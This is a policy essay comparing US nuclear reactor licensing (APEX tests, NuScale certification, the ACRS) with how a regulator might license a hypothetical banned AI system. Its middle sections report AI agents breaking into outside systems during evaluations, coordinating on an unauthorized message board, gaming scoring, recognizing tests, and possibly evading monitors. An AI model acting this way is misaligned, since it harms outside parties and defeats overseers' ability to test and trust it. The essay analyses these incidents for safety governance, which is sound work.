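APEX does not match the AP1000 exactly. It runs at up to 400 pounds per square inch, less than a fifth of the reactor's operating pressure, and water and steam have different properties at lower pressure. This distorted the results of the analysis of how the pressure falls by up to a factor of two. Escaping steam also carries liquid water out of the reactor, an effect called entrainment. When the water level in the vessel is low, APEX loses water this way four to six times as fast as the reactor would. The engineers could accept the faster water loss because it makes the test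 harsher than reality.

The NRC used about 75 APEX tests in its review of the AP600, a smaller predecessor of the AP1000. For the AP1000 it sponsored eight more between June 2003 and July 2004, all with more equipment failures than the design has to withstand. The core stayed cool in most of them. But when two of the four last-stage valves failed during a simulated pipe break, the water fell below the top of the heater rods, and in two tests the rods heated up. In a fueled reactor that could have been the start of core damage, but APEX has heaters instead of nuclear fuel, so the tests put only the heaters at risk.

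The APEX tests show whether the computer models correctly predict the movement of water and steam, and the models must then predict it for the full-size plant. APEX has no chain reaction, fission products or fuel to melt, so it cannot establish how the reactor's power would respond to an accident or how fuel would fail. Eight tests also cannot establish how often a valve sticks.

Westinghouse also tested individual parts. For a heat exchanger with C-shaped tubes, it ran experiments on three straight tubes in a tank of water. To check that the results applied to C-shaped tubes, it made "blind" calculations for an experiment in Japan that used them, according to NRC's *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002). In a blind calculation, analysts predict the result before they see it, so they cannot adjust the model to fit.

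### Borrowing data from demonstration reactors

Some companies will soon have evidence from working reactors. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly Defense) can authorize demonstration reactors without an NRC license. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses, test data and other information from these projects (Reuters, *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects*, 2026).

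The rule adds a paragraph to section 50.43 that gives applicants another way to show that a design's safety features work. They must explain how the reactor's earlier authorization by the DOE or DOW satisfies the NRC's own requirements, and address any change in its design, function, hazards, site or safety analysis assumptions. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC received 136 comments on its proposal and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. On November 23, the NRC issued optional guidance that maps its requirements in some basic areas for companies that want to use the new route, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

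A demonstration reactor provides better evidence than a test with electric heaters, but the review now depends heavily on the applicant's list of differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors. A demonstration unit might run for a few months at a remote site with its designers in the control room, while the commercial version runs for decades near a town. The executive order behind the rule tells the NRC to consider only risks that arise from the new use, not those the other departments have already addressed, so a difference that the applicant overlooks may never be reviewed.

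Larkfield could be in a similar position if the ban exempted government laboratories and one of them had trained a comparable system. Its list of differences would need to cover the training data, the sequence of training, the tools, the instructions, the users and the length of each task. A reactor engineer can usually explain how a wider pipe will affect the flow, but AI researchers often cannot say which change to a model will matter, because extra training for one purpose sometimes alters its behavior in unrelated situations. The regulator would therefore have to treat more of the differences as important, which would make the government's data less useful.

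### When the hazard begins

All of this testing is possible because a nuclear plant becomes hazardous late and on a known date. Workers can spend years filling the pipes, heating the water, opening the valves and simulating failures before they load any fuel. Even after loading, fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive until the reactor runs. The NRC can therefore demand most of its evidence before the hazard exists.

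AI has no obvious equivalent of the day fuel arrives at a reactor, when the hazard begins. Early in training, a language model learns to predict text and has few ways to affect anything outside the computers it runs on. Later, developers let it practice tasks with software tools and reward it for success. It then acts on computers repeatedly, mostly without a person watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the Claude developer's assessment of its own systems, covers both monitoring and sandboxing (isolating a program so that it cannot affect other systems) during training, which would make little sense if the hazard began only at release.

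A regulator could require developers to pause training for tests, much as reactor operators raise power in steps after loading fuel and run tests at each level. This would help if dangerous abilities developed gradually enough to show up at a pause while they were still weak. The tests would also have to be safe.

Recent experience on that point is discouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly sought information about how the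 evaluation was scored. METR's president discussed the attack alongside wider patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

Other tests have affected outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search of the records missed it.

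These models did harm without being released to the public, whereas APEX could not have contaminated the Oregon State campus with radioactive material because it used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel.

People made avoidable mistakes in these cases. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard, and in the four other cases a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. Better isolation would have prevented much of this, and these cases don't prove that isolation must fail. But the OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated too, and nobody noticed the January incident for seven months. It is hard to see how a regulator could trust such a testing regime with a more capable system.

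Release is still the right point of control for some harms. The danger that criminals will use a model grows sharply when the public gains access, so a license to release it resembles permission to load fuel into a reactor. The danger from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, begins before release. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that some kinds of misaligned behavior are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use within the company. Anthropic also reviews models before it deploys them internally.

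Safety cases for AI still mostly address release. One proposal includes a separate case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that splitting the argument this way hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. For Larkfield, the regulator would want a single argument that starts before training, because the hazard would emerge at some point during the training run, and finding out exactly when would require testing a system that might already be dangerous.

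### Models that can recognize a test

A pump on a test stand works or fails for the same physical reasons as a pump in a power station. The test may involve gentler handling or cleaner water, but unlike some machines with software, the pump cannot detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the conditions of an emissions test and cut their pollution during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

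An AI model may behave differently under test even if no one programmed it to. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as invented companies or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave, and a capable model can notice them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The AISI incident led to a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which both agreed was the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two competing explanations: training had improved the newer models, or the models had become more aware of being evaluated. For a regulator, the first explanation would support approval, while the second would make the good results nearly worthless. If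 the developer and a government institute cannot agree, an agency with less technical expertise should not expect to settle the question from the test scores.

Suppose Larkfield runs 3,000 tests and its model never misbehaves. Dividing three by the number of tests, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves less than 1 time in 1,000 under similar conditions. But if the model recognized 95 percent of the tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only 150 tests are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 50. The regulator would not know what share of the tests the model had recognized. The informative tests may also not cover the most dangerous situations, because a scenario in which a model could do enormous harm is harder to make convincing than a routine office task.

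A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may treat a real computer as part of the exercise. Its behavior would then be weak evidence of what it does when it knows the consequences are real, but the computer's owner would suffer the same damage.

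Evaluators can and should make tests more realistic. But the most realistic test of an autonomous system gives it real tools, networks and people, which are also what it would need to cause harm. AISI's open internet connection added both realism and a means of causing harm. Measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road worked because a few more miles of dirty exhaust did little additional damage. The closest equivalent for Larkfield's system would be watching it in ordinary use, which could happen only long after the decision to build it.

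### An outside review of the evidence

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* is one of the fullest public attempts to argue that an AI system is safe from this kind of failure. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

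METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

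The conditions of METR's review limit how far it can be relied on. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during that process. METR expects different terms in future. An NRC reviewer, by contrast, can commission an experiment like the ones at APEX and does not need the applicant's permission to publish the result.

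METR's reason for agreeing should worry Larkfield. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this argument stops holding as systems become more capable. Larkfield is asking to train a system capable enough to fall under the ban, so it could not use the argument. It would have to rely on evidence about aims and safeguards, and METR found that part of the case much less convincing.

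### A ladder of smaller systems

The best reply to these difficulties is to build up to the full system in steps. Larkfield would train a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and test each one in isolation. It would use the results to predict how the next model would behave, and continue only if the prediction was right. Serious flaws should then appear while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. Anthropic already relies partly on this argument, citing its experience with earlier models as a reason to think it has not missed severe misalignment in its current ones.

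Reactor designers also use evidence from smaller designs to support larger ones. The AP1000 kept the general arrangement of the AP600 but raised the core's thermal power from 1,933 megawatts to about 3,400. Westinghouse argued that the change was incremental and that the AP600's tests and computer models also applied to the larger plant. In March 2002 the NRC's staff largely agreed but identified several places where the evidence did not apply to the AP1000.

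One was the heat exchanger, where Westinghouse's boiling formula predicted more cooling than experiments had shown when heat passed through the tubes at a high rate. The error became significant in the AP1000, which would run the heat exchanger harder than the AP600. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a monitor that catches nearly all the misbehavior of small models. If the misbehavior it misses is mostly the cleverest kind, its record will look excellent until a model misbehaves that way often.

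A second gap was that a scaled test of the containment was valid only for steady conditions, not for rapidly changing ones. Larkfield would instead have trouble testing for slow changes, since its smaller models might perform well on tasks that last an afternoon, while the full system is meant to work for months. Over months, small errors can accumulate, and a system can acquire passwords, money or collaborators that it would not get in a short test.

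The most serious gap concerned entrainment, the loss of water with escaping steam. The staff found that the AP600's tests did not cover the conditions needed to check the AP1000's entrainment models. Westinghouse had never tested the last-stage valves separately for the AP600, reasoning that it had sized them conservatively and that the APEX-style tests of the whole system included them. Oregon State then modified APEX, raising core power by 67 percent and the valves' flow area by 76 percent, and the NRC's eight tests supplied the missing kind of data. The tests confirmed that significant amounts of water escaped through the valves.

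The ladder worked in this case because the reviewers had a list of the physical processes that mattered in each accident and could calculate which ones would grow stronger in a larger plant. AI researchers can predict some broad measures of a model's performance from the computation used to train it, but they have no comparable list of the processes that produce dangerous behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that relevant capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.

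Results from one model are most likely to mislead about the next when the new model gains an ability that changes what the earlier tests measure, such as the ability to recognize a test. Scores could improve steadily across a series of models because the models are getting safer or because they are getting better at spotting evaluations. Learning to evade the monitor would have a similar effect, because any later clean record could reflect either good behavior or undetected misbehavior.

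Without a theory, the regulator has only the ladder's own record, which will be short. Suppose Larkfield correctly predicts the behavior of five successive models. If each prediction had a 45 percent chance of failing, Larkfield would still get all five right about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The regulator could therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 45 percent per step, and this limit applies to the next step only if that step is like the previous ones. Smaller steps would provide more predictions and make each surprise less dangerous, but they would cost more and take longer.

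Larkfield might instead propose to train the full system and keep it contained, with no network connection, few tools and short tasks. This would be its version of a prototype with extra safety features. But under the logic of the demonstration-data rule, the company would have to explain the differences in network access, tools and task length between the contained system and the one it wanted to use. Good behavior by a system with little opportunity to misbehave is weak evidence of how it would behave with more opportunity. Tests of the contained system could still reveal bad behavior, which would be a good reason to refuse the next step.

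The regulator could adopt blind prediction with little change. Before training each model, Larkfield would deposit its forecasts with the regulator, including how often the model would deceive its overseers, evade the monitor and recognize a test. Outside evaluators would then run tests the company had not seen. A wrong forecast would halt the series until Larkfield could explain the error and correctly predict a new set of results.

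The law would also limit how high the ladder could reach. If the ban allows only models well below the kind Larkfield wants, the last step will be the largest and have the least evidence behind it. A cautious regulator might respond by approving only the next model above the legal limit. Each approval could be reasonable on its own evidence, but enough of them would end the ban without any legislature having decided to lift it.

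## The application and the staff review in stages

Larkfield's ladder of models would put a regulator's decision between one training run and the next. Reactor applicants also face a long series of decisions, but most concern documents, because the NRC tries to find a design's faults while the design exists only on paper.

NuScale Power took a small reactor design through the whole procedure between 2008 and 2023, and the NRC has published an unusually frank account of the review. NuScale's plant would hold up to 12 reactors in one pool of water, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity. Its cooling water circulates because hot water rises, so the design has no emergency diesel generators and needs no pumps to inject water after an accident. Patel reports that the July 2026 proposal would amend Part 52, among other regulations, so some details of the procedure may soon change.

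### Talks before filing

NuScale began discussing its design with the NRC eight years before it applied. The NRC charges for such talks, which cost NuScale $12 million, according to *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 2012 NuScale sent the NRC a list of places where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules. In 2015 it proposed that six operators run all 12 reactors from one control room, although the NRC's staffing table covered at most two reactors per room.

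NuScale also submitted topical reports, each on a single method or feature. Once the NRC approves a report, the applicant can cite it instead of justifying that method or feature again.

Pre-application talks are voluntary and do not authorize anything. Their main benefit is to bring out disagreements while they are easier to resolve. In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the NRC staff credited the talks with settling some key topics before NuScale filed its application. The talks also give an applicant years to teach the regulator to see the design as the applicant does, a danger that would be greater for a new AI agency with few experts of its own. The NRC keeps documents from the talks on file for outsiders to read, and an AI agency could do the same.

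In its list of departures, Larkfield might admit that its monitor shares training data with the system it watches, or that nobody has tested the shutdown switch while all the computers were running.

### What goes into an application

Section 52.47 of the NRC's regulations lists what an application must contain. The largest part is the final safety analysis report, which covers the plant's design, its operating limits, and its behavior in the accidents the NRC prescribes. The applicant also describes its PRA and the results, explains the quality assurance program for the design work, and proposes the ITAAC that would later show whether a finished plant matches the design. NuScale's application ran to more than 12,000 pages, according to Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR*.

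Quality assurance rules cover who checks a calculation, how engineers record a change, and what they do after finding an error. Larkfield's regulator would badly need equivalent rules because a training run depends on thousands of small choices about data and rewards. If an engineer changes a reward halfway through without recording it, the rest of the application no longer describes the system Larkfield is training.

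### The check for completeness

The staff first decides whether an application is complete enough to review, and acceptance means only that the review can start. NuScale submitted its application in a letter dated December 31, 2016, and the NRC accepted it in March 2017.

The NRC probably started its review of NuScale's design too early. The company had not finished the required piping design, and the staff still needed tests of a new kind of valve in the emergency cooling system. NuScale did this work while the NRC reviewed the rest of the application, and it changed the design in response to some of the results. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues". It now wants applicants to list any unfinished work when they file.

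An AI regulator could be stricter and refuse to start the review period until the list of unfinished design work is short. If the period starts while the applicant is still designing, the regulator has less time to review the design.

### Questions and audits

One of the two main ways reviewers get missing information is to send a request for additional information, which is a formal written question. The answer goes into the official record, where the staff can rely on it. The NRC proposed 30 days for each answer, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70 percent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues.

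In an audit, the staff examines calculations and test records that the company has not submitted. In this case it did so through an electronic reading room. Audits help reviewers decide what to ask for, but a safety finding must rest on the official record. The staff concluded that it had sometimes sent questions when it should have audited first. For NuScale's next design, it used audits to reduce or eliminate the questions, according to NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*.

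This combination would suit AI well. A regulator with the NRC's powers could ask to see examples like those missing from the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* and, if it wanted to rely on them, first require the company to put them on the record.

The NRC had more trouble with how it divided the work. It gave parts of the application to different specialist branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the whole. Electrical engineers, for example, could not properly judge the chapter on electric power until their colleagues had established that the reactor could survive without power. The staff recommended a smaller team with mixed expertise for future designs. An AI agency with separate teams for monitoring and training would have the same problem, because how good the monitoring has to be depends on how far the training can be trusted.

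### Six phases

The staff writes its safety evaluation in successive drafts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's independent expert committee, reviews two of them. NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives the dates for that design.

| Phase | Work | Completed for NuScale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preliminary safety evaluation and requests for information | April 16, 2018 |
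| 2 | Safety evaluation with open items | July 12, 2019 |
| 3 | ACRS review of that evaluation | July 12, 2019 |
| 4 | Advanced safety evaluation with no open items | December 12, 2019 |
| 5 | ACRS review of the advanced evaluation | July 31, 2020 |
| 6 | Final safety evaluation | August 28, 2020 |

An open item is a question on which the staff cannot yet reach a finding. Open items are a useful model for AI certification because reviewers must write down what they do not know and show it to independent experts well before they write an approval.

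The phases are less orderly than they appear in the table. The NRC treats their end dates as commitments to the public, and a senior official must approve any change, according to the NRC's *Background and Purpose for Providing Detailed Review Schedules for Design Certification Applications*. For NuScale, the NRC counted phase 2 as complete although its evaluation of the accident analysis, perhaps the most important chapter, was still preliminary. Phase 5 then slipped by five weeks because NuScale changed its design again.

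### What the reviewers accepted

NuScale's design did not meet some rules written with other reactors in mind, and the NRC granted 17 exemptions. One rule requires electric power for safety equipment, but NuScale's safety systems do not need it. Another requires a plant to be able to test its whole containment for leaks. NuScale's containment is a steel vessel that inspectors can examine in full, inside and out, and the manufacturer would test it by filling it with pressurized water before use. The NRC accepted these checks as serving the same purpose.

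A third exemption is more concerning. NuScale calculated that under certain conditions late in a fuel cycle, the chain reaction could restart after a shutdown if one control rod stuck. Power would stay below 10 percent, which the passive cooling system could handle. The NRC independently verified the results and granted the exemption.

NuScale's emergency cooling starts when large valves open, but opening them at high pressure could damage the fuel, so a new, small blocking valve holds each one shut until the pressure falls. Reviewers often assume that any one active part will fail. NuScale did not assume this for the blocking valve, which raised a policy question. In July 2019 the commissioners told the staff not to assume it either, citing the NRC's safety goals and its policy of using risk estimates. The NRC's final rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), defends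 this as consistent with past practice. In effect, an argument from low risk replaced a fixed engineering rule. Larkfield's regulator should be slow to do the same, because it would have no failure rates to support such an argument.

### Three questions left open

The NRC certified the design with three safety questions unresolved. The most serious concerned the steam generators, in which water boils inside coiled tubes while hot reactor water flows around the outside. Flow in such tubes can surge, slow and reverse, an instability called density wave oscillation. NuScale put a small restrictor at the inlet of each tube to steady the flow.

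NuScale stated in an early revision of the application that the restrictor "precludes density wave oscillations", but in the next revision said only that it would reduce them "to acceptable limits". The staff relied on these statements and noticed the gaps only after issuing the advanced version of its evaluation, which was supposed to have no open items. NuScale had tested the restrictors only with steady forward flow and had not checked that its computer model could predict the oscillations. A broken restrictor could damage several tubes and interfere with the systems that cool the core.

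The other two questions were about radiation. NuScale had calculated doses as if a shielding wall were solid, although large pipes pass through it. NuScale also had not determined whether a system that samples gas after an accident might leak, or how much radiation a worker would receive while closing the system's valve by hand.

The NRC concluded that NuScale had not shown that its steam generators met two of the general design criteria. It certified the design anyway and left all three questions to whoever applies to build the plant. It reasoned that each problem was narrow and that a later applicant could supply the missing information without affecting the rest of the design. This is defensible for a reactor because nobody can build one with a certification alone.

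Larkfield's regulator could also defer some questions, but only to a stage before the relevant hazard. It could wait until deployment to examine how the company screens customers, but it could not wait until after training to ask whether the monitor works during training. It would also find it harder to call a problem narrow, because retraining has side effects.

### Six years and half a billion dollars

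The NRC published the final rule on January 19, 2023, just over six years after NuScale filed. The staff had finished its safety evaluation 29 months earlier, so the rulemaking took about two fifths of that time.

In 2018 NuScale expected to pay the NRC $55 million to $65 million for the review and rulemaking, on top of the fees for the early talks. The NRC had forecast $40 million, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The six completed certifications listed in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each. The average was 179,395 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. That many hours would cost about $57 million at the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

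NuScale's own work cost far more. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reports that the company said in 2020 it had spent over $500 million and more than 2 million labor hours preparing the application. The first plant was planned for Idaho, but NuScale and the Utah utilities backing it canceled the project in 2023 after cost estimates rose. The cancellation cost the US government $183 million, according to E&E News' *IG cites DOE oversight ‘failures’ on NuScale nuclear project*.

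Most certified designs have had a similar fate in the United States.

| Certified design | Filed | Rule | Built in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | September 1987 | May 1997 | No |
| System 80+ | March 1989 | May 1997 | No |
| AP600 | June 1992 | December 1999 | No |
| AP1000 | March 2002 | January 2006, amended December 2011 | Yes, at Vogtle 3 and 4 |
| ESBWR | August 2005 | October 2014 | No |
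| APR1400 | Review began 2015 | 2019 | No |
| NuScale, 50-megawatt version | December 2016 | January 2023 | No |

An unused approval does no harm, and under an AI ban it might even be welcome. But with the others unused, American construction has tested only one of the seven certifications. Even after a long review on paper, much of that design's trouble was left to discover on site. The NRC approved nearly 200 license amendments during the building and startup of Vogtle 3 and 4, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

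### Approvals that go part of the way

Before the final rule, the NRC's staff can grant an applicant a standard design approval, which needs no rulemaking. NuScale received one on September 11, 2020, two weeks after the final safety evaluation. An applicant for a construction permit or operating license can cite the approval, as NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design* explains. The staff and the ACRS must then rely on it unless significant new information appears, but it does not bind the commissioners.

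NuScale sought only this kind of approval for its second design. The review had four phases instead of six and one ACRS review instead of two. The NRC issued the approval in May 2025, two months early.

This kind of staff approval would suit an AI ban because engineers could publish a finding on Larkfield's plan without committing legislators to lifting the ban.

The construction permit under the older route is also a partial approval. In March 2025 a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow applied to build the Long Mott Generating Station in Texas, with four gas-cooled reactors supplying electricity and steam to a Dow plant. Patel (2026) reports in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR* that the staff completed its safety evaluation on October 30, 2026, and the NRC issued the permit on November 9.

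In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), the staff found reasonable assurance, from the preliminary design, that "the final design will conform to the design basis" with an adequate safety margin. This finding predicts the result of engineering work that Dow and its partner, X-energy, have yet to complete. The NRC can make this prediction because the reactors cannot receive fuel without a separate operating license. Dow has not yet decided to build and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

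The same finding for Larkfield would be that the trained system will probably behave acceptably, judging by the training plan. A regulator could not leave that question to a later license.

### Stages for Larkfield

A staged procedure for AI could still work if each approval released one thing that the company did not have before.

| Stage | What approval would release | What Larkfield would show first |
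|---|---|---|
| Compute | A fixed amount of computing, on machines that an outside operator controls | Security, metering and shutdown that inspectors have tried on site |
| Training | One training run, in installments | The complete safety case, including safeguards that hold if training goes wrong |
| Internal use | Listed tasks within the company | Forecasts of the system's behavior that proved correct, and a monitor that caught planted misbehavior |
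| Deployment | Use by outside customers | The record of internal use, and safeguards against misuse |

Only the compute stage resembles Long Mott. Computers that are not yet training a model are about as harmless as an unfueled reactor, so the regulator could approve them while parts of the training plan were still preliminary.

The training approval would be easier to withdraw if the outside operator released computing in installments, each just enough to reach the next agreed pause. At each pause, the regulator would compare the results with Larkfield's forecasts before the operator released more. Pauses could be rare while the model learns to predict text, but would need to be frequent once it trains with software tools.

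The line between training and internal use needs to be defined, because developers run a model constantly while training it. One workable test is whether anything the model produces enters the company's own code, research or decisions. Without such a test, Larkfield could have the half-trained system write its monitoring software and count that work as training.

Internal use should also require its own approval, separate from approval to train or deploy the system. Otherwise, a company that could never sell its system might still profit from months of the system's research.

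### Money already spent

A staged review can reject a flawed plan before the company has spent most of its money. Suppose Larkfield's plan has a flaw that should rule it out, and the company would spend $50 million on its application, $4 billion on computers and $1 billion on training. If the regulator finds the flaw in the written application, Larkfield loses about 1 percent of what it would lose after training. This is a good reason to review the hardest questions first, even when the easier ones are ready sooner.

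But the same figures mean that later decisions would be made under pressure. A refusal after training could bankrupt Larkfield. Its lenders, its employees and any government that had shared the cost would all object. The money would be gone whatever the regulator decided, so it should not affect the decision. But critics of the 1956 construction permit for Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, warned that in practice money already spent would influence the regulator.

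The certification record does little to show how strong this pressure is. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists seven applications as of 2015. The NRC had certified five designs, a sixth review had stopped after seven years and the equivalent of $91 million in fees, and the seventh was still under way after $95 million. The NRC had refused none of them. Reviewers may be reluctant to refuse, or years of questions may lead applicants to fix or abandon weak designs. NuScale's history gives some support to both explanations, since the company redesigned its valves during the review but also received certification with a known gap in its steam generators.

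An AI regulator could reduce the pressure by limiting what an applicant can lose. Computers, unlike a containment building, have other uses, so Larkfield could rent them and return them after a refusal. The regulator could also publish, before each stage, the results that would end it, when nobody yet knew whom those results would hurt. Neither measure would recover the cost of the training run, which is another reason to make most refusals before training.

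### Twenty doublings

AI advances much faster than these reviews. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. At that rate, it would double about 20 times in the six years NuScale's review took, and five times in 18 months, the limit that applied to the NRC's review of Long Mott.

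Five doublings multiply the length of a task by 32, turning a day's work into more than six weeks' work. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. The second figure is not a forecast, but it rules out reviewing AI at NuScale's pace while development continues freely.

The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a design does not become more dangerous during review. NuScale's reactor posed the same hazard in 2023 as in 2016, and so would an unchanged plan from Larkfield. Delay matters because the applicant will want to switch to better methods, and the reviewers will then be judging a plan the applicant no longer intends to carry out.

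An effective ban would remove much of this pressure. The doublings come from companies racing to train larger and better systems, and Larkfield would have less reason to revise its plan if no competitor could lawfully overtake it. The regulator could then spend several years on its review without approving something obsolete.

Progress in algorithms might continue anyway. Researchers could look for more efficient training methods using mathematics alone or small models that the ban allows, and chips would keep improving for other uses. Suppose the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. By the end of an 18-month review, the computing Larkfield had requested could produce a result that would have needed about five times as much at the start (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). An approval that specified only an amount of computing would therefore permit a much stronger system than the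 one the staff had studied.

The approval would also have to specify the training method and data, and treat any improvement as a design change that needs review. Larkfield would dislike this, and NuScale's experience suggests that frequent changes would make the review slow and expensive. Better algorithms would also make it cheaper to break the ban in secret. That justifies stronger enforcement, but it is a poor reason to hurry Larkfield's review, since approving one company's system does not stop another from building its own.

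AI could also speed up reviews. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) analyzed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95 percent of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants raised no issue that blocked progress. Dave proposes that AI agents handle these exchanges and estimates that an application could then take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale. The savings would come mostly from routine questions. The problem with NuScale's steam generators was different, because someone had to notice that a claim had changed between revisions and that no test supported the new one. AI might be good at that too, but if Larkfield's regulator used it, the reviewing model would need to come from a developer with no stake in the answer.

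## Independent review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts who are supposed to have no stake in the outcome, also reviews reactor applications. It works separately from the NRC's staff and writes to the commissioners about the safety of each application. It cannot approve or refuse applications, and the commissioners can reject its advice, but they must wait for its report, which is public, before they certify a design.

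### What the law guarantees

Congress established the committee in section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* in the U.S. Code). The commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms, and the members choose their own chair. They review applications and safety studies that the commissioners refer to them. They also advise on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

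Section 182b, in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, requires the committee to review every application for a permit to build a commercial power reactor or a license to operate one. The committee's report becomes part of the public record, except for any classified material.

Neither section mentions design certification. The committee's role there comes from the NRC's own rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which require the commissioners to send it the application and receive its report on the parts that concern safety. The NRC could therefore drop the committee from certification by amending a regulation, but only Congress could drop it from construction permits. The statute doesn't cover certification because the NRC created that process 32 years after Congress made the committee's reviews compulsory. A legislature that wanted a similar committee for AI could avoid this gap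 by requiring the committee's report before any approval to train or run an otherwise banned system, whatever the agency called that approval.

Members have backgrounds in fields such as reactor operation, risk assessment, accident analysis and materials science, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2024). The NRC's recent call for candidates (2026) put more emphasis on experience with new kinds of reactor. Members spend about 100 days a year on the work and undergo financial and security checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). The act gives them a daily fee, although that title calls them unpaid.

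The members see the application and the staff's draft evaluations, and they question both the staff and the applicant in person. They have met in public since 1973 but can close a session to protect trade secrets. The committee gives its formal advice in letters that, according to the NRC, express the members' collective opinion, and a member who disagrees can attach separate comments. Anyone can look up its old letters, including those in the NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*.

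### The letter the AEC kept back

The committee has its legal protection because of a dispute over Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build it. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a type that uses liquid sodium as coolant and can produce more fuel than it consumes. Few such reactors existed, and the core of a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted during a test two months earlier. Nobody yet fully understood that reactor's behavior.

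In 1956 the AEC had the power to abolish the ACRS, which it had created. On June 6 of that year, the committee told the AEC that it knew of no calculation showing that the Enrico Fermi reactor would be unsafe at its proposed site, but that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The committee had made the same point more mildly in July 1955, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962).

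The AEC did not publish the letter. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, revealed the committee's doubts at a congressional budget hearing, and the AEC then asked Congress to keep the letter itself confidential. On August 4 the AEC granted the construction permit. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was satisfied that the company could prove the reactor safe before it ran, and the AEC could still refuse an operating license if the company failed to do so.

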